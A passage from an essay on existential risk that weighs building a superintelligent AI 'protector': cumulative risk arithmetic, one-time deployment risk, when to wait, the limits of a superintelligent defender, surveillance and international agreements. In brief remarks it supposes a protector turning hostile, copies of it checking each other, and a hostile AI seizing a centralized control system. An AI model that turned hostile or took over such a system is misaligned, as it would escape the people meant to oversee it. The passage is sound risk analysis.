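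The last row shows that falling risk does not always give humanity a chance of lasting forever. If the risk is 1% in the first century, 0.5% in the second, 0.33% in the third and so on, it approaches zero, but so slowly that the sum of the risks grows without limit, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. In practice this would hardly matter, since the chance of survival would take nearly 10^30 centuries to drop to one half. As long as no single century brings certain disaster, humanity has some chance of lasting forever if and only if the risks of all the centuries add up to a finite number.

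If the future has an end, a tiny constant risk can also be acceptable. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years, according to *What is existential security*. But for any level of risk that people could realistically estimate or achieve, lasting safety requires the risk to keep falling, though it need not reach zero.

Ord thinks each generation might not have to work harder than the last, because some improvements, such as better institutions for managing risk, help in every later century too. New dangerous technologies might also run out at some point. A protector that learned from every near miss could speed up the decline in risk, but a steady stream of new inventions could cancel it.

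The calculation should also include the protector's own reliability. If there is a constant 0.1% chance per century that it becomes hostile or stops working, the top row of the table applies, however well it handles everything else. To avoid this, it would have to become more trustworthy over time, perhaps by having several versions of itself check each other. Such checks would help only to the extent that the versions make different errors.

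### The risk of building it

Humanity takes the risk of building a protector only once, while other risks accumulate every century. Ord calls this one-time risk a transition risk and Bostrom calls it a step risk, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Suppose that a world without a protector has a constant 1% risk of catastrophe per century, and that building one has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, after which the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century. Humanity then has a 95% chance of surviving the transition and a 90.5% chance of surviving every century after it, so its chance of surviving forever is about 86%. Without a protector, the chance of survival falls below that figure after 16 centuries and continues to fall toward zero.

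Even if the gamble looks worthwhile to someone who cares about the distant future, it may be better to wait. If a century of safety research would lower the 5% risk to 2%, waiting would lose 1% and save 3%. The same reasoning applies to shorter delays. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, but stressed that all such estimates are very speculative. It also warned that people who mainly want to survive themselves should be willing to accept more risk than that. Better safety techniques might therefore lead them to go ahead sooner, leaving the danger as high as before.

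Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the choice from the standpoint of people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. That conclusion doesn't carry over to humanity's survival, because a person who will otherwise die of old age has much less to lose than a species that could last for millions of years.

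### What more intelligence can't fix

Even a superintelligent protector can't respond to something it can't observe. Its only option against vacuum decay, for example, would be to prevent any experiment that might cause it. On Earth, a protector also needs sensors and enough time to act on what they detect. A settlement around a star ten light-years away would wait at least 20 years for an answer to a call for help, so it would need its own protector, which could also fail.

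A superintelligent defender could search for unknown threats much better than people can, but it couldn't confirm that it had found them all. Demski's main objection to Buterin was that a superintelligent attacker would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of and prepare for. This would be less of a problem for a superintelligent defender that was well ahead of every attacker. Otherwise, an attacker could still find a method the defender had missed.

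The protector also needs to know what counts as harm. In an early paper on the ethics of superintelligence, Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might create a world that seems desirable to us now but permanently lacks something essential to human flourishing. A protector could prevent extinction and still cause an existential catastrophe of this kind.

Close control restricts people's freedom, however intelligent the controller is. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the protector might have to watch everyone to stop the most dangerous individuals. A superintelligence could do so with fewer mistakes than human officers, and perhaps without letting any person see the recordings, but people would still live under supervision they couldn't escape. Buterin adds that a hostile AI could take over a centralized system of control and use it for attack. *Vitalik Buterin on Human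 Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that make people safer without taking away their freedom. Clean air fits that description well, but it's harder to imagine a sanctuary technology for a weapon that anyone could make at home and that no filter or wall could stop.

AI could also support human institutions instead of replacing them. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) recommends speeding up AI applications that help people understand the world and coordinate, along with those aimed at particular risks. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that people worried about catastrophes put too much effort into defensive technology and too little into the political institutions that investigate and neutralize threats. Countries could use such institutions to limit who builds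 superintelligence, which would leave a defender with fewer attackers to stop.

Agreement would be hard to reach. Noah Weinberger, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, points out that the United States and China are competing to build advanced AI and that each can veto UN Security Council resolutions. Buterin suggests a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware. He notes that some of the technology for securing hardware against attack would also help inspectors verify compliance. He expects militaries to push for exemptions and thinks granting them could make the risk worse.
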